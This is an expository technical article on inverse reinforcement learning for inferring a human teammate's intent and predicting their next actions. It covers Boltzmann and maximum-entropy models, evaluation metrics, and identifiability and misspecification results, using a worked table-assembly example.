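# Inverse reinforcement learning for inferring a partner's intent and predicting its next actions in human-AI teams

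## How a partner's intent is inferred and its next action predicted

Suppose a robot and a person are assembling a table together, and the robot has to fetch the part its partner will need next. The robot can wait for a request, or it can infer the person's plan from the parts they have picked up so far and start fetching the next one before being asked. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for making such inferences. An IRL method takes a record of an agent's behaviour and infers a reward function, a numerical description of what the agent is trying to achieve, that would explain the behaviour. A teammate can then use the reward function to predict what the agent would do next.

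Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Control engineers call it inverse optimal control. Prediction was an early use. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists work on predicting taxi routes, pedestrian movements and the rounds of patrols that a robot had to evade. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023) gives the example of a car factory where a person sets out parts for a robot to weld. The robot could wait for an order or for the person to put the part on the bench, but it would work much better with the person if it could infer which stage of the assembly they had in mind and predict where the next part would go.

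### The vocabulary of the problem

IRL borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The state $s$ is the situation at one moment, which here consists of which parts are on the table frame and which are still in their bins. An action $a$ is something the agent can do in that state, such as reaching for a leg. The dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For example, reaching for a leg usually ends with it in hand but occasionally with it on the floor. The reward $R(s,a)$ is a number for how much the agent values taking that action in that state.

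Later rewards matter too, though usually less than immediate ones. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward according to how far off it is: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 now. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and the value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect from there on:

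$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the same sum for an agent that takes $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. Picking up a screwdriver can therefore have a high value even if it earns no reward itself. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest $Q$. The full model is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

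Reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for the policy. IRL runs the other way. In the formal statement that Arora and Doshi give, the observer has everything in the decision process except the reward, plus a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions the agent took in them. The task is to find the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. (The literature calls the observed agent "the expert", because much of the early work had robots learn from skilled pilots and drivers. An ordinary colleague will do.)

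A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour, and many less trivial rewards will fit a given record equally well. Each IRL method is partly a way of choosing among these rewards.

### From watching to predicting

The robot first records its partner's states and actions as pairs $(s_1,a_1), (s_2,a_2), \ldots$. Its designers have already chosen what counts as a state, and usually also which features of a state or action could matter to the partner, such as the distance walked, the number of tool changes, or whether the heavy parts go on early. Many methods then treat the reward as a weighted sum of those features, $R(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$. Inferring the partner's intent then means estimating the weights $\theta$, so the inferred intent cannot include a feature the designers left out.

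Next the robot needs a model of how the partner turns wants into actions. Suppose it took the partner to be perfectly rational. One clumsy reach would then rule out every reward function under which that reach was a mistake, and people do fumble. Most methods therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are likelier but never certain:

$$P(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a')\right)}$$

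$Q_\theta$ is the value of an action if the partner's reward weights are $\theta$, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the partner picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always picking the best action. The formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and $Q_\theta$, so doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward.

The formula is convenient, but it is not an empirical finding about people. Hoffman and colleagues object that reward-maximising models leave out habit and impulse, and that people often act on memories that a description of the present state does not include.

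Given a decision model, the robot fits the reward by searching for weights that make the recorded actions likely. It then solves the decision process for those weights to get a policy, which gives the probability of each action in the partner's current state. To predict several steps ahead, the robot runs the policy forward through the dynamics, drawing an action, then the state that follows, then another action, a procedure researchers call a rollout. In practice, fitting the weights also requires solving the decision process, because the robot can only compute how likely a reach for a leg is under a candidate reward by planning the assembly as though it had that reward itself. It has to plan again for each new candidate, which takes most of the computing time.

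### Two intents and one observation

Suppose the robot considers just two intents and thinks them equally likely. Under intent A the partner wants to fit the legs first, and under intent B the shelf. Action $x$ is reaching for a leg and action $y$ is reaching for the shelf. Under A the values of $x$ and $y$ are 2 and 0. Under B they are 0 and 1. The rationality parameter is 1. The Boltzmann formula then gives

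$$P(x \mid A) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}} \approx 0.88, \qquad P(x \mid B) = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{1}} \approx 0.27$$

The partner reaches for a leg. Bayes' rule multiplies each intent's prior probability by the probability of the observed action under that intent, and rescales so that the results sum to 1:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.77$$

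One reach has moved intent A from 0.50 to about 0.77. When the next table comes down the line and the partner faces the same choice again, the robot averages the two policies according to how much it believes in each:

$$P(x \text{ next}) \approx 0.77 \times 0.88 + 0.23 \times 0.27 \approx 0.74$$

Before the observation, the same sum gave 0.57. A second reach for a leg would raise the probability of intent A to 0.91 and the predicted probability that the partner reaches for a leg next to 0.83. Even if intent A were certain, this prediction could not exceed 0.88, because a partner who wants the legs first still reaches for the shelf about one time in eight.

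The inferred intent depends heavily on the rationality parameter, which is the robot's assumption about how reliably the partner's actions express the partner's wishes. A single reach for a leg raises the probability of intent A to 0.95 when the parameter is 3, but only to 0.54 when it is 0.1.

The robot also needs to average the two predictions. If it averaged the two sets of values instead and then applied the Boltzmann formula once, it would get a probability of 0.79, which is slightly too high, because it would be predicting the behaviour of a partner with the averaged values, who has neither intent.

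### When the possible intents do not fit on a list

A real partner may weigh speed against effort against tidiness in any proportion, and the robot can't write out every combination. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, carried the calculation above over to a continuous space of rewards. The posterior probability of a reward function is proportional to its prior probability times the Boltzmann probability of every recorded action:

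$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations. The product form rests on an assumption that the agent's policy stays the same throughout. The prior is where background knowledge goes in. If most states probably don't matter to the agent, a prior that peaks at zero suits the problem; if a few states are goals and the rest are not, a prior with weight at both extremes suits it better.

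Computing this posterior exactly is infeasible for any sizeable problem, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm takes a small random step from one reward function to a neighbouring one, checks whether the optimal policy has changed, updates the policy if so, and accepts or rejects the step by comparing the two rewards' posterior probabilities. After many steps, the visited rewards approximate the posterior. They tested it on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated agents that were good but not perfect, and it came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. Simulated agents are an easy case because the experimenters know there is a reward function to find.

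A different line of work starts from feature counts, which are the totals of each feature along a path, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns in a drive. The path's total reward is the weighted sum of these counts, so two policies with the same average counts earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this fact in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to build an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, though it may not recover that function.

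For prediction this leaves a gap, because many different distributions of behaviour share the same feature counts and they disagree about what comes next. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, closed it with a principle from statistics. Among all the distributions over paths that match the observed counts, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no preference beyond what the counts require. Where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has a simple form:

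$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ its feature counts, and $Z(\theta)$ the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Finding the weights that make the demonstrations most likely comes down to repeating one update with a small step size $\eta$:

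$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\left(\tilde f - E_\theta[f]\right)$$

The term $\tilde f$ is the average feature count in the demonstrations, and $E_\theta[f]$ is the average count that the current weights predict. If drivers average eight miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts six, the weight on motorway miles goes up. The update stops when the two averages agree. If each action has a certain outcome, the likelihood has no local maxima below its global maximum.

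Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts without listing every path, since the number of paths grows rapidly with their length. A backward pass from the goal computes the probability of each action in each state, and a forward pass from the start then computes how often the agent is expected to visit each state. Multiplying these visits by each state's features and summing over states gives the expected counts. When actions have random outcomes, the formula becomes an approximation, which works as long as the randomness has little effect on how people behave.

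The maximum-entropy model is closely related to the Boltzmann formula from earlier, but the two can give different predictions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann model that chooses action by action, using the value of the best continuation, splits the probability evenly between the two possible first turns, so the route with its own first turn gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. Which model is right depends on how people choose routes.

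Ziebart and colleagues tested their maximum-entropy model on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The traces covered over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments, which they described using 22 features. Given the start and end of each of 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared, on average, 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. Most of the agreement therefore comes from taxi drivers taking sensible routes, and the learned preferences add about six percentage points.

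### Copying the behaviour, or picking from a list of goals

A robot can also predict its partner's actions by behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to fit the probability of each action in each state directly to the data. This requires no model of the dynamics, no planner and no theory of rationality. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes cloning, which recovers a policy from the demonstrations, from IRL, which recovers a reward whose near-optimal policy reproduces them. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Modeling Human Behavior*, make the same distinction between learning the behaviour and estimating the feedback that produced it.

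The usual argument for inferring a partner's reward instead of cloning its policy is that rewards transfer better to new situations. Suppose somebody moves the bin of legs from the left of the bench to the right. A cloned policy that has learned "reach left at the start" now predicts the wrong reach and needs new demonstrations. A robot that has learned that the partner wants the legs on first can plan with the new layout and predict a reach to the right. Ramachandran and Amir make this argument, as do Arora and Doshi. It is a good argument as long as the inferred reward captures what the partner cares about, but the reward could also reflect incidental features of the old layout, so this has to be tested.

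The other option is to fix a list of goals in advance and infer which one the partner is pursuing. Hoffman and colleagues found this to be the common practice in human–robot collaboration, where "intent" tends to mean one of several objects, a position in space, or one of a few strategies. Such systems are fast and easy to inspect, but they can only infer goals on their lists. If a partner wants something the designers didn't think of, the system will infer that the partner wants one of the listed goals and is behaving oddly.

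The line between goal recognition and IRL is not sharp. Strictly speaking, the two-intent example above only involves choosing from a list, and *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) describes its robot's inference as IRL even though the robot selects from a finite set of rewards. In its fuller form, IRL learns the reward from data, whereas in goal recognition a designer supplies it.

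The two also combine well. Ziebart and colleagues used road preferences learned from thousands of trips to guess which of five possible destinations a single driver was heading for. For each destination, their formula takes the ratio of how good the remaining journey looks from the driver's present position to how good the whole journey looked from the start, and multiplies it by the destination's prior probability. A driver who has spent ten minutes going west has made poor progress towards anything in the east, so the eastern destinations become less likely. If two destinations both lie to the west, the route so far can't separate them, and their relative probabilities depend on the priors.

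### How to score a prediction

Researchers judge these methods by several measures, and a good deal of confusion comes from reading one as if it were another.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of steps at which the partner takes the action predicted as most likely. It ignores confidence, so a robot that gives the correct reach a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes confidence into account. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the robot gave to the action the partner took, averaged over steps, and lower is better. In the two-intent example, where the robot predicted another reach for a leg with probability 0.74, that reach would score 0.30 and a reach for the shelf 1.34. The penalty has no upper limit. If two predictors of a choice between two actions are each right nine times in ten, the one that always gives its prediction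 a probability of 90% scores about 0.33, and the one that always gives 99.99% scores about 0.92.

On the taxi study's real data, the maximum-entropy model beat the action-by-action model by only about 1.5 percentage points in shared distance, but it gave a typical route nearly three times as much probability (an average log-probability of −6.85 against −7.91). The choice between them therefore matters little for a robot that uses only the single best guess, but it does matter for one that weighs several possible futures.

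Trajectory error compares whole sequences of behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures it as the divergence between the expert's and the learned policy's probability distributions over trajectories. Applied researchers often just run the policy and observe the outcome. Small errors add up quickly over a trajectory. If mistakes were independent, a predictor that is right at 95% of steps would get twenty steps in a row right only 36% of the time. Mistakes are seldom independent, since a wrong step can lead to states that the demonstrations never covered.

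Reward recovery measures how close the inferred reward is to the true one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores it as a weighted average of squared differences between the two. This requires knowing the true reward, so in practice the measure is used in simulations. Arora and Doshi criticize comparing rewards directly. Doubling every reward and adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policy, so a large error can be harmless. Two rewards that agree almost everywhere can still produce quite different behaviour.

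They also see a problem with counting matching actions, as does *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), because a policy can agree with the expert's in nearly every state and still go wrong in the one where a wrong move is disastrous. They prefer to measure how much reward, under the true reward function, the learned policy loses compared with the expert's. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports a quantity of this kind, called regret, separately from reward error.

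The robot's owner cares about the team outcome, which includes whether the table gets built, how fast, and whether the person would work with the robot again. That outcome depends on both the prediction and what the robot does with it. If fetching the wrong part wastes only two seconds, a team can do fine with a mediocre predictor. Even with an excellent predictor, the team can do badly if the robot interrupts the person at the wrong moment.

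In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show how far the measures can diverge. They fitted several predictors to people's play in two simulated road tasks, with 52 people crossing a street and 47 overtaking on a highway, and tested the predictors on episodes held back from the fitting. The figures below compare behaviour cloning with a simple rule based on the time to a collision and with standard adversarial IRL, which learns a reward by training a classifier to tell people's behaviour from a learned policy's. The last column is the average gap between each person's success rate and the policy's when it played the task itself.

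| Task | Predictor | Top-1 accuracy | NLL | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street crossing | Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 0.948 | 0.190 |
| Street crossing | Time-to-collision rule | 0.485 | 1.170 | 0.514 |
| Street crossing | Adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 15.67 | 0.280 |
| Highway | Behaviour cloning | 0.794 | 0.617 | 0.141 |
| Highway | Time-to-collision rule | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.146 |
| Highway | Adversarial IRL | 0.629 | 4.422 | 0.123 |

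On the highway, behaviour cloning predicts the next action correctly far more often than adversarial IRL. When each policy drives the whole episode, however, the IRL policy's results are slightly closer to people's, though the test covers only four traffic scenarios. On the street crossing, cloning does better on every measure. Cloning's lead in negative log-likelihood is expected, because its training minimises roughly that quantity.

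Adversarial IRL predicts the right action 55% of the time on the street crossing, which is better than the collision rule, but its NLL there is 15.67. Both tasks offer five actions, so giving each a probability of 0.2 would score 1.61. Adversarial IRL can only score 15.67 by giving some of the actions people took a probability of practically zero. Its probabilities are therefore less useful than treating all five actions as equally likely, and a robot that used them to decide when it was safe to move would risk moving when it was not.

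The collision rule fails differently, by taking actions at the wrong times. On the street crossing, it uses each action about as often as people do, with an average deviation of 2.8 percentage points against 2.4 for cloning, but its success rate differs from theirs by 51 points.

### When the partner is watching too

Much of IRL was developed for agents that do not change their behavior in response to the model predicting them, such as taxi drivers choosing routes in Pittsburgh. Ramachandran and Amir make this assumption explicit by requiring a policy that does not change over time or in response to earlier events. A teammate's policy changes in both ways. Fuchs and colleagues treat the mutual influence between people and AI as a defining feature of systems in which they work together.

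The most immediate consequence is that the partner's action depends on the robot's. Lee and colleagues condition the probability of a human action on both the state and the robot's action, writing it as $P(a^H \mid s, a^R)$. In the table example, suppose the robot has already picked up a leg. A partner with intent A now gains nothing from reaching for that leg and may as well get the shelf ready, so under A the values of $x$ and $y$ become 0 and 1, as under B. The partner reaches for the shelf. A robot that takes its own action into account learns nothing about the partner's intent from this, and its belief in A stays at 0.50. A robot that leaves out $a^R$ still uses the old values and lowers its belief in A to 0.14. It mistakes a sensible division of labour for a change of plan and will probably put the leg down.

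A person's abilities can also make their intent harder to infer. Lee and colleagues had people work with a robot to collect items on a shopping list that only the person knew, when each partner was unable to pick up certain items. A person who leaves a tin on the shelf may not want it, may be unable to lift it, or may expect the robot to get it. The robot therefore tracks the person's intent, capabilities, and beliefs about what the robot can do. It earned higher task rewards in a study with 28 people. The model does not include full mutual reasoning because it assumes the person follows a fixed policy. Without that assumption, the robot would have to reason about the person reasoning about the robot, and so on indefinitely.

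People also change as they work with a partner. Hoffman and colleagues argue that this adaptability quickly makes inferences about people outdated, and that most current systems don't adapt in return. Some researchers build the change into the model, for instance by assuming that the person watches the robot's last few actions, guesses its strategy, and switches to it with some probability. Hoffman and colleagues object that such models track the change without explaining it, and so are of little use on a new task. People can also adjust their behavior to help the robot. In cooperative IRL, a version of the problem in which both partners know that the robot is trying to learn the person's reward, the person can choose actions that help the robot learn it.

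A predictor fitted to recordings of people working alone, or with an earlier robot, has learned how people behave without the new robot. Once the new robot starts fetching parts based on its predictions, it changes the choices it is trying to predict, so a predictor that scored well on the old recordings may soon become less accurate.

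## What theory says about recovering intent and predicting behaviour

Even if a robot could watch its partner build tables forever and learn the exact probability of every action in every state, it would not know the partner's reward function, because many different rewards lead to the same probabilities. The robot can use any of these rewards to predict the partner's next reach at the same bench. But if somebody rearranges the bench, different rewards from this set can lead to opposite predictions.

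Much of the theory assumes unlimited data of this kind. The assumption is unrealistic but useful, because if an ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, no algorithm can resolve it by collecting more of the same data.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The simplest example of a reward that fits any behaviour is zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal. The Boltzmann model rules it out for most partners, because a partner with zero reward would choose all actions equally often. A rescaled reward is harder to rule out, because larger rewards with a proportionally smaller rationality parameter predict the same behaviour.

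Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and let the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the state and action. Shaping replaces $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any path, the added terms cancel between consecutive steps. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the second step, whose rewards are discounted by $\gamma$, subtracts it. If the potential is zero when the task ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the partner cannot influence the state they started in. Every action available in a state $s$ therefore loses the same amount of value, so $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula by the same factor, so the action probabilities do not change.

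Two such rewards can look different. Suppose a partner is assembling a table with four legs and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The first reward gives 10 for finishing the table and nothing for anything else. Let the potential be the number of legs on the frame, dropping to zero when the job ends. The shaped reward then gives 1 for each leg fitted and 6 for finishing, and subtracts 1 for each leg that the partner takes off or leaves on an abandoned frame. The first reward suggests a person who wants a table and the second a person who enjoys fitting legs, but both would behave identically in every state.

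Random outcomes make the partner's reward even harder to identify. Suppose a partner who reaches for a leg picks it up nine times in ten and drops it otherwise. A reward of 1 for picking it up and 0 for dropping it averages 0.9 per reach, and so does a reward of 0 for picking it up and 9 for dropping it. A planner uses only the average, so the recordings can't show whether the partner wants to hold the leg or drop it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) uses the term redistribution for changing the rewards of individual outcomes without changing their average. It proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling turns one into the other.

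If a partner is Boltzmann-rational and its rationality parameter, discount factor and dynamics are known, the only remaining ambiguities in its reward are shaping and redistribution. Adversarial IRL also recovers a reward only up to shaping, as Kim and colleagues note, and even that result assumes that each action's outcome is certain.

### Predicting behaviour in the same setting

This ambiguity does not make a robot's predictions worse if it only has to predict more of the behaviour it has already seen. Rewards that differ by shaping or redistribution give the same action probabilities, so the robot can use whichever one its algorithm finds.

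A robot that is wrong about how its partner plans, for example because it assumes the wrong discount factor, could still find a reward that reproduces the partner's choices exactly, as long as nothing restricts the form of the reward. This is possible because, as Skalse and Abate point out, any policy that gives every action some probability is the Boltzmann policy for some set of action values, and some reward function produces any given set of values. Most robots, however, can only infer rewards of a restricted form. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of five features, for example, a wrong assumption about planning can make the predictions wrong too.

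The maximum-entropy model comes with a guarantee for this more realistic case, in which the robot knows only some average feature counts. Let $\tilde f$ be the partner's true averages, and let $P_\theta$ be the maximum-entropy distribution over paths with the same averages. Substituting its formula into the definition of log loss gives

$$E_{\text{partner}}\left[-\log P_\theta(\zeta)\right] = \log Z(\theta) - \theta \cdot \tilde f$$

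The right-hand side depends on the partner only through $\tilde f$, so the model's average log loss is the same for every partner with those feature counts, whether they plan perfectly, plan badly or follow a habit. One of these partners behaves exactly as $P_\theta$ describes. Any other predictor has a higher average log loss on that partner, because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Every other predictor therefore has a higher worst-case loss over these partners than the model does.

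Suppose a partner can build the table in three ways, which need zero, one and two tool changes respectively, and averages 0.5 tool changes per table. The maximum-entropy model gives the three ways probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. A partner who makes zero or one change with equal probability has an average of 0.5, and so does one who makes zero changes 75% of the time and two changes 25% of the time. The model's log loss is 0.90 against either partner. A predictor that assigned a probability of 0.5 to zero changes and 0.5 to one would have a log loss of 0.69 against the first partner but an infinite loss against the second.

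The guarantee bounds the error in predicted behaviour and has no bearing on whether $\theta$ is the partner's real reward. It doesn't require the partner to have a reward at all. It does have several conditions:

- The feature counts have to be the partner's long-run averages. A short recording supplies only an estimate of them.
- The guarantee covers average log loss over whole paths. It does not extend to top-1 accuracy or to each separate step.
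- If actions have random outcomes, the argument needs the maximum causal entropy model, which adds a bonus for randomness in the partner's choices but not for randomness in the world, and it needs the correct dynamics.
- The partner's averages must not change. Moving the bins changes how far the partner walks and which tools are close by, so the old averages no longer apply.

Even a model with the best possible worst case can predict poorly. If the designers use only features that have the same value on every path, the model gives all paths equal probability, and the guarantee still holds.

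### Predicting behaviour in a changed setting

Suppose an agent at a junction turns right because that way leads to a goal. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal explains the turn, and so does a reward of 1 for turning right. With a rationality parameter of 3, both rewards predict a right turn with probability 0.95. A robot that initially considers the two rewards equally likely will still do so after watching a thousand right turns, because each turn is equally probable under both.

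If the outcomes are swapped so that left leads to the goal, the agent turns left with probability 0.95 under the goal reward and 0.05 under the action reward. A robot that considers the two rewards equally likely therefore assigns a probability of 0.50 to each turn. Its thousand earlier observations do not help it tell the rewards apart, but one observation in the new setting does. If the agent turns left, the probability of the goal reward rises from 0.50 to 0.95.

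This example weakens the usual case for IRL over behaviour cloning. A cloned policy would predict a right turn after the swap, and so would a robot whose algorithm had selected the action reward. IRL does better only if the algorithm selects the goal reward, and the recordings provide no basis for that choice. Designers usually settle the choice by allowing only rewards for outcomes. That is often sensible, but some people do prefer reaching with their right hand, and a reward for outcomes alone can't represent that preference.

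The two rewards in the example differ by redistribution, and Skalse and Abate show that the difficulty is general. Under any of the standard models of the agent (perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy), the inferred reward may have the wrong best policies once the dynamics or the discount factor change, even if the model is exactly right and the data are unlimited. A change of starting point is harmless, because a robot that has learned the full policy can cope with a partner who begins with a half-built table, a state the policy already covers.

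Shaping terms can also distort the robot's planning when the discount factor changes. Suppose the robot infers a reward containing shaping terms for the discount factor $\gamma_1$ and then plans with $\gamma_2$. The terms no longer cancel, and each visit to a state $s'$ adds a spurious reward of $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\Phi(s')$. Since $\Phi$ can be any function, the spurious reward can outweigh the real one even if the discount factors are close.

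These results are about guarantees, so they show that an algorithm may pick a reward that transfers badly, but not how often it will. Two kinds of extra information narrow the choice of reward. The first is a restriction on what the reward can be. In the most extreme case that Skalse and Abate discuss, the partner is rewarded for only one specific transition, and the discount factor then does not affect which policies are best.

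The other is variety in the settings where the agent is observed. In 2016 Amin and Singh divided the ambiguity into two parts. The first, rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it, is harmless. The second can be removed by observing the agent act optimally in a class of environments that includes all possible dynamics. It isn't possible to try every arrangement of the bins, but the junction example needed only one change, because that change distinguished the two rewards. If a robot's candidate rewards imply different actions in a particular layout, the robot would learn more from one table built in that layout than from another hundred built in the old one.

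### Telling what a person wants from how badly they plan

Amin and Singh's result assumes an optimal agent, and the Boltzmann model assumes that people deviate from the best action at random, but real mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without knowing how a person plans.

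One model describes a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and blind spots. The observer knows the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and wants to infer $R$. This is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward fits if the planner produces $\pi$ for every reward.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them, and they find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

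- The person has a reward of zero and a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes in each state, and greedily maximises it.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and greedily minimises it.

The proof is that any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate $\pi$, so their program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so it is close to the minimum length. A similar argument shows that any sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length, with the signs of both the reward and the planner reversed. Simplicity alone therefore can't rule out that a person carefully assembling a table is trying to avoid having one and getting every step wrong.

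The proofs assume a deterministic policy and a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that a realistic planner has to specify many details of human bias, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine.

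Their result concerns only the reward, and they assume that the observer can already predict the person's actions perfectly in the observed setting. The reversed explanation predicts just as well as the sensible one in a new setting, provided that its planner is the exact opposite of the sensible planner there too. A partner who wants no table and always does the worst thing for that aim behaves, in any layout, like one who wants a table and always does the best thing. The difference matters to a robot that tries to help, because acting on the reversed reward would mean taking the table apart. By contrast, the reward for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes does fail in a new setting. It applies the reward for going "right" to every state, so it fails for the same reason.

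A more ordinary case is a partner who carries the legs over one at a time although there is a trolley behind the door. They may like the walk, or they may not have noticed the trolley. Both explanations predict the same trips today. If the robot wheels the trolley out, the first predicts that the partner will keep carrying the legs one at a time, and the second predicts that they will start using the trolley.

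Moving the trolley into view can therefore separate the two explanations, but only if we assume that people use a convenient tool once they have seen it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards people are likely to have. People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Some researchers assume a particular bias, such as short-sightedness, and infer its strength together with the person's preferences. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

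I don't think this argument rules out a robot inferring a teammate's intent, and Armstrong and Mindermann also write that it gives no reason for despair. But it does mean that an inferred intent always depends partly on what the designers believed about people, so in practice it matters how much harm a mistaken belief does.

### What a wrong model of the partner costs

Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes each standard model tolerates. They assume finite sets of states and actions, unlimited data and a fixed policy. They count an inference as successful if the inferred reward has exactly the same best policies as the true one.

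By that criterion, the Boltzmann model does fairly well. It works with any partner who gives every action some probability and takes the best action most often. For example, a partner who makes the best reach 60% of the time, however much better it is than the alternatives, does not follow the Boltzmann formula, but the robot will still infer a reward with the right best policies. If the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong rationality parameter, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy. The model of a perfectly optimal partner tolerates no mistakes even by the weaker criterion.

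None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. The longer treatment in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this to any model of the agent whose predictions shaping and redistribution leave unchanged, which should include most of them. The discount factor is the more worrying of the two, because designers tend to choose it rather arbitrarily and have no easy way to check it afterwards. (False beliefs about the dynamics, on the partner's side or the robot's, are a large subject of their own.)

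These theorems all concern the reward and don't bound the error in predicted actions. A robot with a wrong discount factor and a flexible reward can still predict perfectly in the observed setting. The criterion is also all-or-nothing. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct best policies, but their 2022 paper doesn't prove this.

### Partners who change their minds

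A discount factor also makes the robot assume that a person is impatient in a particular way. Under exponential discounting, each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so a person's preference between two plans never changes just because time has passed. Behavioural scientists have found that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, fits people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a gym membership.

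Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home at any point earns 0 and ends the episode. With $k=1$, the full plan looks worthwhile at the start:

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

Once the person has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and going home looks better.

The person's next action depends on how they deal with their own inconsistency. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A naïve person buys it but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. All three have the same reward and discounting, so a robot given both exactly could still predict the wrong action if it assumed the wrong type. Under exponential discounting the three types act the same way, which is why standard IRL doesn't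 have to choose between them.

Skalse and Abate then ask how much the behaviour of such a person reveals, if the robot has the right discount function and the right type and the task is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. For the naïve and sophisticated types, the observed policy fixes the reward up to a modified form of shaping. That is enough to predict more of the same behaviour. It isn't enough to work out what the person would do with a different discount function. In almost any environment where actions affect what happens next, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same observed behaviour but a different best policy under exponential discounting. (The exception is an exponential discount factor that happens to match the person's discounting over the first step.)

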